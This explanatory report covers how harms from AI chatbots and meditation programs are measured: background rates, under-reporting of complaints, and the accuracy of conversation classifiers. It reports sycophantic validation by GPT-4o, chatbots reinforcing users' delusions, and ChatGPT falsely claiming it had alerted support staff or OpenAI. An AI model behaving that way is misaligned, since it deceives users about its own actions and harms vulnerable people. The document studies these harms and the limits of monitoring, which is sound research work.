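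Van Dam and Galante (2020), in *Underestimating harm in mindfulness-based stress reduction*, objected to the claim that this was "strong evidence" against harm. About 23% of the clinic data were missing, and people who have a bad experience are less likely to fill in the final form. Hirshberg and colleagues estimated the missing scores statistically, adjusting for gender and year of participation, but Van Dam and Galante argue that this was not enough to account for people who left because of harm. The study also ended with the course, although teachers encourage people to keep practising alone and to go on retreats, where more serious trouble may begin.

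The comparison between the clinic group and the waiting list is also weak because people were not randomly assigned to them, and those at the clinic were much more distressed at the start. People often sign up for help when they feel at their worst, and many would improve somewhat whatever they did next.

Van Dam and Galante also argue that a waiting list may itself do harm. People who hoped for treatment and did not get it may expect to feel worse, and then feel worse as a result. On the list of medical symptoms, the waiting group in Hirshberg's study deteriorated by 0.64 standard deviations, a large decline for people who were meant to carry on as usual. If disappointment was partly responsible, their scores overstate the background rate and make the course look safer than it is. A better comparison group would take a different course that offered as much attention and reason for hope.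 At least one of the trials appears to have included such a group, which took a health education programme, but the analysis of harm did not use it.

The fairest comparison in the study is small, with 156 people in one group and 118 in the other. At a rate of 3.6%, about six people in the first group and four in the second would get significantly worse. If the course had doubled that risk, there would have been about 11 cases against four, a difference too small to rule out chance. The evidence makes it unlikely that these courses commonly leave people with worse symptoms than waiting would. It is much weaker evidence about rare harm, later harm, or harm that the questionnaires did not cover.

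### What subtracting the background rate can show

In the earlier example, subtracting the background rate left 2 extra cases of worse sleep per 100 nightly chatbot users. But a product may also spare some people a problem they would otherwise have had, so the difference is really

rate in users − rate in non-users = share harmed − share spared.

The same difference of 2 users in 100 would result if the chatbot harmed two people and spared nobody, or if it harmed five and helped three sleep who would otherwise have slept worse.

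This matters for the trials in which meditation appeared to be protective. Suppose 20 in 100 people on a waiting list get worse. Among 100 similar people, a programme prevents this in 15 but makes five others worse, so ten get worse in total. The trial would correctly find that the programme halved the rate of worsening, but the two totals would not show that the programme caused five of those ten cases.

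Average scores hide even more. If 60 of 100 users improve by five points, 30 stay the same and ten get worse by ten points, the average improvement is two points. In the two samples that used the meditation app, about 54% of people had a meaningful improvement in depression and 11% had a meaningful decline. An average would have hidden that 11%, although without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of these people would have improved or declined without the app.

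That figure also depends on how large a change researchers require before counting it. Beloborodova and colleagues counted a change of about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Baer, Crane and colleagues (2020) required about one standard deviation in their study of the teachers and students described earlier, *Frequency of Self-reported Unpleasant Events and Harm in a Mindfulness-Based Program*, and a smaller share of people met that threshold.

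Researchers can look for a harmed minority by comparing similar people within a randomised trial. If people with a history of trauma get worse more often on the programme than on the waiting list, an overall benefit should not reassure them. Researchers need to choose such groups in advance, because anyone who tests enough subgroups will eventually find one that seems to do badly by chance. They also need enough people in each group, which is hard when the harm is rare.

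### Why people's own explanations are weak evidence

A person who sleeps badly after taking up meditation doesn't know how they would have slept without it. The students in Beloborodova's first sample used the app in March and April 2021, when the pandemic gave them plenty of other reasons to feel anxious. To answer a question that begins "as a result of meditation", they have to work out which reason was responsible. They may blame meditation for something it did not cause, or make the opposite mistake, as Nadia may be doing when she blames her job.

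Experts who judge cases one at a time can also miss real harm. *How experiences become data*, a study of two trials of malaria and HIV drugs, found that more detailed questioning turned up extra problems but didn't add to those that staff attributed to the drugs. The paper warns that a pooled analysis could still show some of the extra problems to be drug reactions. Suppose 30 of 200 people on a drug get headaches, compared with 15 of 200 on a placebo. A doctor could reasonably dismiss each of the 30 headaches because it looks like any other headache. Only the comparison with the placebo group suggests that the drug caused about half of them.

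A personal account is more convincing when the harm occurs close in time to the suspected cause and the details are specific. If someone has flashbacks every time they close their eyes to meditate, and at no other time, there is good reason to suspect the meditation. For severe or prolonged harms that are too rare for a trial to detect, detailed study of individual cases may be the best evidence available, and Beloborodova and colleagues accept it for such harms. They object to treating a person's attribution as proof when the problem is mild and common.

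Comparisons require asking everyone in the same way and equally often. Non-users can't say whether they sleep badly "because of the chatbot", so researchers can ask both groups whether they sleep less than they did six months ago, then separately ask users what they think caused any change. *Developing a process for assessing the safety of a digital mental health* describes a trial in which researchers go through a checklist every fortnight with most participants and every week with those at high risk. The weekly group may report more problems because researchers ask more often, so the trial's analysis plan allows for this.

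### When the users were lonely to begin with

In the meditation app study, loneliness at the start was the most consistent predictor of adverse experiences. For each additional standard deviation of loneliness, the odds of reporting more frequent adverse experiences were 70% higher among the students and 54% higher among the adults. The heaviest users of an AI companion may also have been lonely before they started using it, which can badly distort a comparison with the general public.

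Suppose that 40% of lonely people sleep badly, compared with 20% of everyone else, and that 70% of an AI companion's users are lonely, compared with 30% of the public. Even if the companion had no effect on sleep, 34% of its users would sleep badly, compared with 26% of the public. Comparing those two figures would wrongly attribute the eight-point difference to the product. The right comparison is with non-users who were equally lonely at the start. This requires measuring loneliness before people begin using the companion, because the companion may change it.

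A user's earlier loneliness doesn't rule out harm from the product. An AI companion might harm lonely people most, for example by taking up evenings they would otherwise have spent looking for company. A company that attributes all its users' distress to their earlier problems is making a causal claim without a comparison, as is a critic who attributes it all to the product.

Symptom questionnaires may be especially likely to miss harm in people who are already unwell. In both app samples, the people who started with the most anxiety were the least likely to show an increase, probably because their scores had little room to rise. An AI companion user already near the top of a loneliness scale could lose their last close friend and score much the same as before. Asking whether they still see that friend would detect the change.

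The reassuring results also come from screened participants. Beloborodova and colleagues excluded students with severe depression, and adults with a history of psychosis or mania or with serious alcohol or drug problems. This is a sensible precaution, but it removes some of the people most likely to come to harm. A general-purpose chatbot has no such screening, so a low rate of harm in a similarly screened trial could not show how those people would fare with it.

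## What do complaint logs and volunteered reports catch?

Researchers running a trial can ask every participant the same questions every two weeks. Once a chatbot is on the market, the cheapest evidence of harm to collect is what people volunteer, such as complaints to the company, reports to a regulator or support group, and stories told to journalists.

Before a harm reaches a complaint log, someone has to notice it, link it to the product, think it worth reporting and find somewhere to report it. The recipient then has to file it as a harm rather than, say, a billing dispute. Some cases drop out at every step, and the losses compound. The figures in this table are invented, and each percentage applies only to cases that got past the step above.

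| Step | Sudden crisis | Gradual loss of sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 90% | 40% |
| They link it to the chatbot | 70% | 20% |
| They think it worth reporting | 80% | 20% |
| They find a channel and use it | 50% | 50% |
| The recipient files it correctly | 80% | 80% |
| **Share of harms that reach the log** | **20%** | **0.6%** |

If each harm struck 1,000 people, the log would contain about 200 reports of a crisis and six of lost sleep. Anyone who judged by the log would think crises were about 30 times as common, when the two were equally common. A better complaint form would not help much. Even if everyone who wanted to report lost sleep found a way to do it, the log would contain only 13 of the 1,000 cases, because most people in Nadia's position don't notice the change or blame a new job, so they never want to report it.

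A relative can sometimes report a harm that the affected person can't see. In March 2025, a woman in Utah complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his medication during a delusional breakdown. She said in the complaint, one of several published in Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, that she couldn't find a contact number for OpenAI, so the company's own complaint log may well contain nothing about her son.

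### How many drug reactions go unreported

Nobody knows what share of chatbot harms gets reported. Medicines are the best-measured parallel, because researchers can search intensively for adverse reactions in a group of patients and then check how many of those reactions had been reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

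Serious reactions were not always much more likely to be reported. In five hospital studies, a median of 95% of serious or severe reactions still went unreported. In five general practice studies, the median was 80%, compared with 95% for all reactions. Another 19 studies covered particular serious reactions to particular drugs, and their median was 85%.

*Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* (Chen, Faviez and colleagues, 2018) quotes the 95% figure without mentioning that it comes from hospitals. It also cites a more encouraging estimate for the United States, where the FDA's reporting system received reports of 20–33% of the minimum number of serious events that researchers expected.

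Even an unmistakable harm can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away in sheets. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports that Canada had 674 cases over six years, and only 4% reached the national reporting programme. Doctors can hardly have overlooked the other 96%, so those cases must have gone unreported after doctors noticed them. Reporting rates can be much higher, though. An Australian study at a single centre found reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

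Multiplying the number of reports can correct for these losses, but the right multiplier has to be measured for each product. If 6% of reactions are reported, each report stands for about 17 cases. At the ends of Hazell and Shakir's middle range, each would stand for between five and six cases, or for 50. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared, for two eye medicines, volunteered reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 daily doses used in an active study. A chatbot company could make the same comparison with users in place of doses, but it would have to run the active study first.

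### Why people don't report

Many people don't report a harm because they don't recognise it. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives* describes a survey in which 43 of the 55 health professionals who had never reported a drug reaction said they would have done so if they had recognised one. Some may have had no cases, but Aung and colleagues put the share of hospital patients who have a drug reaction at 10–17%, so others had probably seen one without realising.

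*Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies of why patients don't report adverse drug reactions. The most common reason was lack of knowledge, which appeared in ten studies and affected 11–73% of participants where researchers gave a figure. These patients didn't recognise the reaction, or didn't know they could report it or how to. Others assumed regulators let only safe drugs onto the market (15–36%), or found reporting too much trouble (4–17%). Some thought reporting was the doctor's job, had already stopped taking the drug, or had seen nothing come of an earlier report.

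Chatbot users could have all of these reasons, and they have no equivalent of a pharmacist to ask whether the product might explain a harm, such as a friendship lost after six months of late-night conversations with a chatbot.

People who report are also unlikely to be typical. In the three studies that found a link with education, better-educated people were more likely to report. Even research on the majority who don't report may miss the people least likely to do so, since the largest study in the review recruited 4,981 participants with a response rate of only 6%.

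Doctors tend to report what surprises them. In one survey cited by Aung and colleagues, 75.6% of doctors gave a reaction being well known as a reason for not reporting it, and 71.1% gave the reaction being trivial. Serious, previously unknown reactions to new drugs were the most likely to be reported, at 81.1%. This habit helps regulators discover harms, because they hear mostly about cases that might teach them something. But it makes counts misleading, since reports can decline as a harm becomes familiar, even if the harm stays just as common.

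### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Gizmodo filed a freedom of information request for a year of FTC complaints about ChatGPT and received 93. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users worldwide at the time. If only one in ten was American, that would be one complaint for roughly every 750,000 American users.

Many of the complaints had nothing to do with mental health. People couldn't cancel subscriptions or had lost money to fake ChatGPT sites, and one person said the chatbot's advice had made a puppy sick. But one complaint was about a person in Virginia who had stayed awake for more than 24 hours in fear of assassination, after weeks of conversations in which ChatGPT described murder investigations and surveillance as real.

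Volunteered reports can also reveal harms that few survey designers would think to ask about. In another complaint, a chronically ill person in Pennsylvania described using ChatGPT to write about past trauma and asking it to save the work. It falsely replied several times that it had contacted human support staff and that help was coming. The person waited for hours, with dangerously high blood pressure by their own account, before ChatGPT responded that it had contacted nobody and saved nothing.

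The FTC had removed identifying details, so Gizmodo couldn't verify the complaints. Some are also hard to interpret. A user in North Carolina accused the company of stealing more than 240 inventions and a "soulprint" over about 18 days. If this user was unwell, the complaint leaves out the most important fact, and a clerk could reasonably file it under intellectual property. Another complaint is presented as "admissible testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that a chatbot helped write it.

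The FTC's database later held about 200 complaints about major AI companies, according to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*. Some were about cryptocurrency services that people had confused with Elon Musk's company xAI. The FTC told FedScoop that it uses complaints to decide where to investigate but doesn't respond to each one. That is a sensible use for unverified reports, because an investigator can ask questions that weren't on the complaint form.

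Complaints can also describe harm from losing a model. One person told the FTC that after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model many users had grown fond of, they shook uncontrollably and could eat only soup, and that their psychiatrist had to adjust their medication. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that users protested when OpenAI prepared to retire the model again in February 2026, partly because they found its replacement cold.

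Their distress could be a sign of dependence or of losing something that had helped them, and could easily be both. Either way, satisfied users had no reason to complain until the company took the product away.

### What 185 accounts reveal

The Human Line Project's online form attracted far more accounts of psychological harm than the FTC complaints did. Between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026, 237 people submitted accounts. Morrin and colleagues excluded 52 that were duplicate, blank or not detailed enough, which left the 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts described earlier. The form was open to people in any country and asked specifically about harm from chatbots, so the larger number is not evidence that harm had increased since the FTC complaints.

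Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account and found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 (55%). In half of those, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Grandiose delusions, such as having a special mission or making a great discovery, appeared in 58 of the 102, and persecutory ones in 35. Almost half of the 102 believed that the AI was conscious. Across all 185 accounts, 39 people had been hospitalized, 16 of them involuntarily, and four had died by suicide.

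The accounts often gave the raters little information. A brief account written months later may not show how firmly someone held a belief, or whether they ever tested it. The raters agreed about delusions in 71% of accounts before a third rater settled their disagreements. Their kappa was 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Affected people seem to have written at a different stage from those who wrote about them. All eight accounts of recovery came from the affected people, while 24 of the 30 accounts of continuing symptoms came from someone else. This fits the researchers' suggestion that people in the middle of a delusion may be unable to report it. But relatives don't see everything, as 12 of the 13 accounts about people under 18 came from the young people themselves.

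Some of the combined percentages are misleading because the forms had different questions. Overall, 32% of accounts mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but the form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses. Among people who wrote about themselves, the figure was 55%.

These accounts can't show how common the harm is. ChatGPT featured in 126 of them, and Morrin and colleagues cite 900 million weekly users. That works out to about one case per seven million users, but the number mostly reflects how few people know about The Human Line Project or would write to it. The 126 may also include people who would have become ill without a chatbot. The accounts also don't show that chatbots validate half of all delusions, since people whose chatbot had challenged their beliefs had less reason to report harm. The researchers describe their results as preliminary signal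 detection and make no claim about prevalence or cause.

The accounts can help researchers write better survey questions. Researchers used interviews with 60 troubled meditators to develop the items for a checklist, and these accounts could supply items for a similar checklist about chatbots. A survey could ask users whether they have come to believe that the AI is conscious, or whether it has claimed a special connection with them, as 20 of the 95 people who wrote about themselves said it had.

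### The update that OpenAI withdrew in days

In April 2025, volunteered feedback appears to have helped expose a problem very quickly after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

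One likely reason was that OpenAI had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, and the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more worried about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable results over its testers' vague unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

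OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It monitored usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

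One critic complained in an OpenAI forum thread called *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that the model called users "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was monitoring that weekend, but doesn't say how much it learned from complaints and how much from its own checks, so the case is only partial evidence for passive monitoring.

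It was also unusually easy to notice. The change was sudden, it reached a huge number of people at once, and a single absurd reply was enough to reveal it. Users could remember how ChatGPT had behaved the week before, and they could object without having been harmed. Someone who gradually stops seeing friends has no single moment to report.

A less obvious warning had come in March, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a flood of puzzling emails. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that the writers said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt it understood them as no person ever had. They volunteered this information, but they weren't complaining. Monitoring only for dissatisfied customers would have missed them or counted them as a success.

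Withdrawing the update didn't solve the wider problem. OpenAI hadn't yet released it when the mother in Utah complained in March, or when the person in Pennsylvania was waiting for imaginary support staff from 3 to 5 April, so it can't have caused either case. Other people filed complaints about delusions and emotional harm in June and July, well after OpenAI had withdrawn it. OpenAI fixed a conspicuous fault in days, but that is little evidence of how quickly it would detect harms that had built up over months.

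### Databases built from the news

Many AI incident databases also depend on a journalist deciding that a harm is worth a story. OECD's *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis* (2026) is a typical entry. Darian DeCruise, a college student in Georgia, alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had convinced him he was a prophet, leading to psychosis and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. The OECD's monitor drew the entry from a news article, and an AI system wrote the summary. Someone with the same experience but no lawyer might never appear in the database.

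Journalists and doctors have also collected cases. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died, according to The Decoder. For Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), a psychiatrist and a student searched academic databases and the press for harms reported between November 2024 and July 2025. They found a wide range, from encouragement of self-harm to advice on starvation diets, and acknowledged that their evidence was "necessarily anecdotal". Some of their examples come from stress tests in which someone posed as a vulnerable user, and these reveal dangers rather than actual cases of harm.

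Adding these collections together wouldn't give an accurate total, because the best-known cases appear in more than one. The three deaths in the newspaper's count include that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025), which accompanied the FTC's inquiry into AI companions, also opens with his death. His chat logs survived, so investigators had far more to examine than a complaint form could provide. A single case with that much detail can justify an inquiry, but investigators can't use it to estimate how many others there are.

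### What publicity does to the numbers

Publicity affects several steps between a harm and a report at once. Suppose a widely read article doubles the share of people who link their lost sleep to a chatbot, from 20% to 40%, doubles the share who think it worth reporting, and raises the share who find a reporting channel from 50% to 75%. The log in the earlier example would then receive 38 reports per 1,000 cases instead of six, a sixfold increase without any change in how people sleep.

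Some of the extra reports that follow news coverage will describe real cases that would otherwise have stayed hidden, while others will come from people who read the coverage and wrongly blamed a chatbot for an old problem. Publicity is also selective, so a month of stories about delusions will probably bring in more accounts of delusions but few of lost sleep. In a database built from news articles, such as the OECD's, extra coverage can add entries directly.

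Drug researchers have a way to look for warning signs without knowing how many people took a drug. The proportional reporting ratio is

share of reports about this product that mention the harm ÷ share of reports about other products that mention it.

If 20 of 100 complaints about an AI companion mention insomnia, compared with 50 of 1,000 complaints about other apps, the ratio is 20% ÷ 5% = 4. That would be a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that the companion's users have four times the risk. If the company then received 100 extra complaints about refunds, the ratio would fall to 2 even if insomnia were just as common among its users. An article about insomnia and AI companions would raise the ratio again.

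Chen and colleagues calculated this ratio for 3,443 posts on French patient forums about methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Earlier comparisons suggested that social media contained less serious events than official reports and more about quality of life, so a forum may be a better place than a complaint log to find a problem like Nadia's. Finding it automatically is harder, since the software scored only 0.57 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and sensitivity when two experts checked its work.

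The date when a harm began can help show whether a rise in reports came from a bad product change or a burst of publicity. Harms from a bad update should start soon after its release, while an article should prompt reports of harms that began at many different times. Only 86 of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied included a usable date, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025.

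The researchers note that in April OpenAI released the sycophantic update and also let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. But the update lasted less than a week, and more people were using chatbots as the year went on. The form also opened in August, so anyone writing about a recent crisis would naturally have given a date in the spring or summer.

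## What do classifier flags on conversations catch and miss?

A company receives a complaint only if someone writes one. A classifier can check every conversation, including those of people who love the product, but only for the problems the company chooses to look for. OpenAI did not at first search ChatGPT conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

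A classifier can look for problems beyond a fixed list of crises. OpenAI has also used AI judges to review millions of conversations and explain what went wrong in them. The judges found problems that users had described, problems that showed only in a slight change of tone, and a few that users apparently hadn't noticed. This could be a good way to discover new harms, but if neither the user nor a human reader can see the problem, only evidence from outside the conversation can show that the judge was right.

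### From conversations to a percentage

Flagging conversations starts with a written definition of each problem, which OpenAI calls a taxonomy. Its taxonomy for emotional reliance has to separate healthy use from attachment that interferes with someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. It takes time to write definitions that different readers will apply in the same way. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study led by Stanford researchers, examined chats from 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The team drafted 53 descriptions of possible user or chatbot behavior, tested them on real messages, and kept 28.

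Next, a cheap automated screen discards conversations that are almost certainly irrelevant. In *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations mentioned earlier, Anthropic used its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which discarded about 93% of conversations, including requests for help with code.

A more capable model then rates what is left. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave each conversation one of four grades, from none to severe. The Stanford-led team skipped the screen and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score every message from 0 to 10 against the team's descriptions. The threshold for a match was 7 for most descriptions, but 9 for suicidal and violent content, to reduce false flags.

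Finally, people rate a sample of the same material without seeing the model's answers. In the Stanford-led study, the model agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of 560 messages. Its kappa was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the human raters themselves. But agreement varied widely by question. On whether a chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities, the model's kappa was 0.08, barely better than chance.

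### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October. The company estimated that in a given week:

- 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.
- 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

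Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* used a figure of 800 million weekly users. At that figure, these percentages correspond to 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the three numbers would overcount.

A weekly rate also gives only a rough idea of how many people are affected over a year. The yearly rate would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 3.6% if they were different people each week.

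The estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so some of its users are bound to be in distress. An already suicidal person whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a helpline counts the same as someone it made worse. Working out how many users would be in distress without ChatGPT would require a comparable figure for non-users, who have no conversations to classify.

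OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a ChatGPT reply was desirable. That is not very high. If the clinicians approved of half the replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 71–77% would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.42 to 0.54. The figure also doesn't measure how well experts can tell which users are ill, and the announcement includes no comparable check on whether the users behind the estimates were really psychotic, manic or suicidal.

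The company warned that its estimates might change materially and that small differences in method matter a great deal when cases are so rare. It also explained that it had to accept some false flags to detect a useful share of the real cases. But it gave no figures for precision or recall, so outsiders can't correct the estimates.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) is about the quality of AI replies in realistic mental health conversations, but it also gives ChatGPT's audience as more than a billion people a week. If the 2025 rate still held, at least 700,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is a big assumption, because the models and the user population have changed, and OpenAI had warned that later measurements might not be comparable.

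### When most flags are false

In its 2025 announcement, OpenAI compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The same thing happens with a harm ten times as common. Take one million users, of whom 1,000 are true cases, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity:

- It flags 900 of the 1,000 true cases.
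- It wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 999,000 users, which makes 4,995 people.
- Its precision is 900 out of 5,895, or about 15%.

The classifier has flagged 0.59% of users, almost six times the true rate of 0.1%. That flagged rate consists of the true cases it detected plus the non-cases it got wrong:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving this for the true rate gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

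true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the numbers above, this is

(0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000895 / 0.895 = 0.001,

which is the correct answer of 0.1%. In practice, however, a company has to estimate the specificity, and a tiny error can ruin the result.

| Specificity the company assumes | Estimated true cases per million users |
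|---|---|
| 99.4% | −117 |
| 99.5% | 1,000 |
| 99.6% | 2,115 |

The company would know something was wrong if its estimate were negative, but an estimate of 2,115 people would look reasonable. Sensitivity matters much less here. If the company assumed 80% instead of 90%, its estimate would rise only to 1,126.

Reviewers would have to check about 19,000 users who were not true cases to measure a false-flag rate of 0.5% to within a tenth of a percentage point. Checking a random sample of the flags takes much less work. If reviewers examined 400 of the 5,895 flagged users and found that 15% were true cases, they could estimate that the classifier had correctly flagged about 900 users, give or take 200. They still wouldn't know about the 100 true cases it missed, which make up only about one in 10,000 unflagged users.

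OpenAI's classifiers presumably have a specificity above 99.5%. If 0.07% is simply the share of users they flagged for psychosis or mania, their specificity for those conditions must be at least 99.93%, which is what it would be if every flag were false. At 99.95%, five out of every seven flags would still be false.

The Stanford-led study shows that very high specificity is possible, at least for single messages. Two researchers read every message the model flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal flags and 82 of the 133 violent ones. If users wrote about half of the 391,562 messages, the model wrongly flagged 12 of roughly 196,000 user messages as suicidal, a specificity of about 99.994%.

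Yet the classifier has 100 chances to wrongly flag someone who sends 100 messages a week. If its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 0.6% of such users every week, so its specificity per user would fall back to 99.4%. Ordinary users probably write fewer ambiguous messages than these 19 people did, so the actual error rate may be lower. A company still needs to check the classifier's accuracy per user before it publishes a percentage of users.

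False flags also take up reviewers' time. At 1.2 billion weekly users, the classifier in the example would produce about 7 million flags a week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in ChatGPT messages. Detection also does little good if nobody hears about it, and *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports such a failure.

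Users may not know whether anyone has seen their conversation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read all of Allan Brooks's chats with ChatGPT, which had left Brooks shaken and worried about his sanity. According to Fortune (2025), Adler found that ChatGPT more than once assured Brooks that it had alerted OpenAI to the way their chat was feeding delusions, when it had not. A user who believes the company already knows about a problem has less reason to report it.

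### Potential harm in 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic rated about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for something broader than a crisis. It measured "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, if a user with vague symptoms feared a rare disease, a response that mentioned more likely explanations and recommended a doctor would be rated "none", while one that confirmed the user's diagnosis without caveats would be rated "severe".

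| Kind of potential | What Claude might do | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Confirm a false belief | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | Decide for the user what is right or wrong | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | Write a personal message that the user sends unchanged | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

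The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, the most common use. People use AI companions mainly for personal conversation, so a companion could have a much higher overall rate than Claude even if it behaved no worse.

The researchers also rated four circumstances that might make distortion more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300, and severe attachment to Claude in one in 1,200. Distortion potential was generally more common in conversations where these circumstances were more severe.

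#### How well did Anthropic check the ratings?

One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare with the model's. The model gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one grade 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because there are only four grades, so rating every conversation "mild" without reading it would come within one grade on everything except the severe cases.

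Fifty conversations are also far too few to test such low rates. The screen passed 110,233 conversations to the larger model, which rated about 1,140 of them severe for reality distortion. If the larger model wrongly gave that rating to just 1% of the conversations it read, nearly all of the severe ratings would be wrong. Most such errors would probably be moderate cases graded too harshly, so the conversations might still be worrying, but the count of severe ones could be badly wrong.

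The screen also wrongly discards some conversations. In a separate test of 5,000, it discarded about 12% of those that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The researchers acknowledge that their method gives a broad picture rather than a precise rate.

#### From potential to actual harm

A conversation with severe potential for distortion may do no damage, because the user may ignore what Claude writes. Anthropic therefore ran further classifiers on conversations rated moderate or severe to look for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. It found roughly one case of apparent reality distortion for every ten conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. For action distortion, the ratio was about one in fifty.

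The researchers think these figures are probably lower bounds, since people may regret something and never return to tell Claude. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false flags would push the estimate up. The team had only a handful of positive examples to check the classifiers against. If the classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in 4,000 as reality distortion, those errors would account for about half of the flagged cases.

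Users rated conversations with the potential for harm more favourably than average, but not those in which they had apparently acted against their own judgement. However, Anthropic found that users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their conversations more favourably than average. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most continued to hold the beliefs rather than expressing regret.

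Regret was more common among people who had sent messages that Claude wrote or coached them through, often to partners or relatives. A typical comment was "I should have listened to my intuition". Looking for regret may be a reasonable way to find bad advice about messages, but it would miss many people with delusions.

In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have become worse in this respect, or people may have become more willing to confide in it. Better models may also have made fewer simple mistakes, so fewer people sent feedback about those and troubling conversations made up a larger share of the rated conversations. Anthropic could not separate these explanations.

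### What the text leaves out

A classifier can't detect skipped dinners that Nadia never mentions. Even if she writes that she skipped one because she was tired, a careful human reader would have no reason to flag it.

Another limit of classifiers is that "we cannot reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript," as Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*. Two people can use similar words in very different states of mind. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, and some who sound severely disordered pose no danger to anyone. A classifier will more easily flag patients who talk a lot, so it can miss some of those at highest risk.

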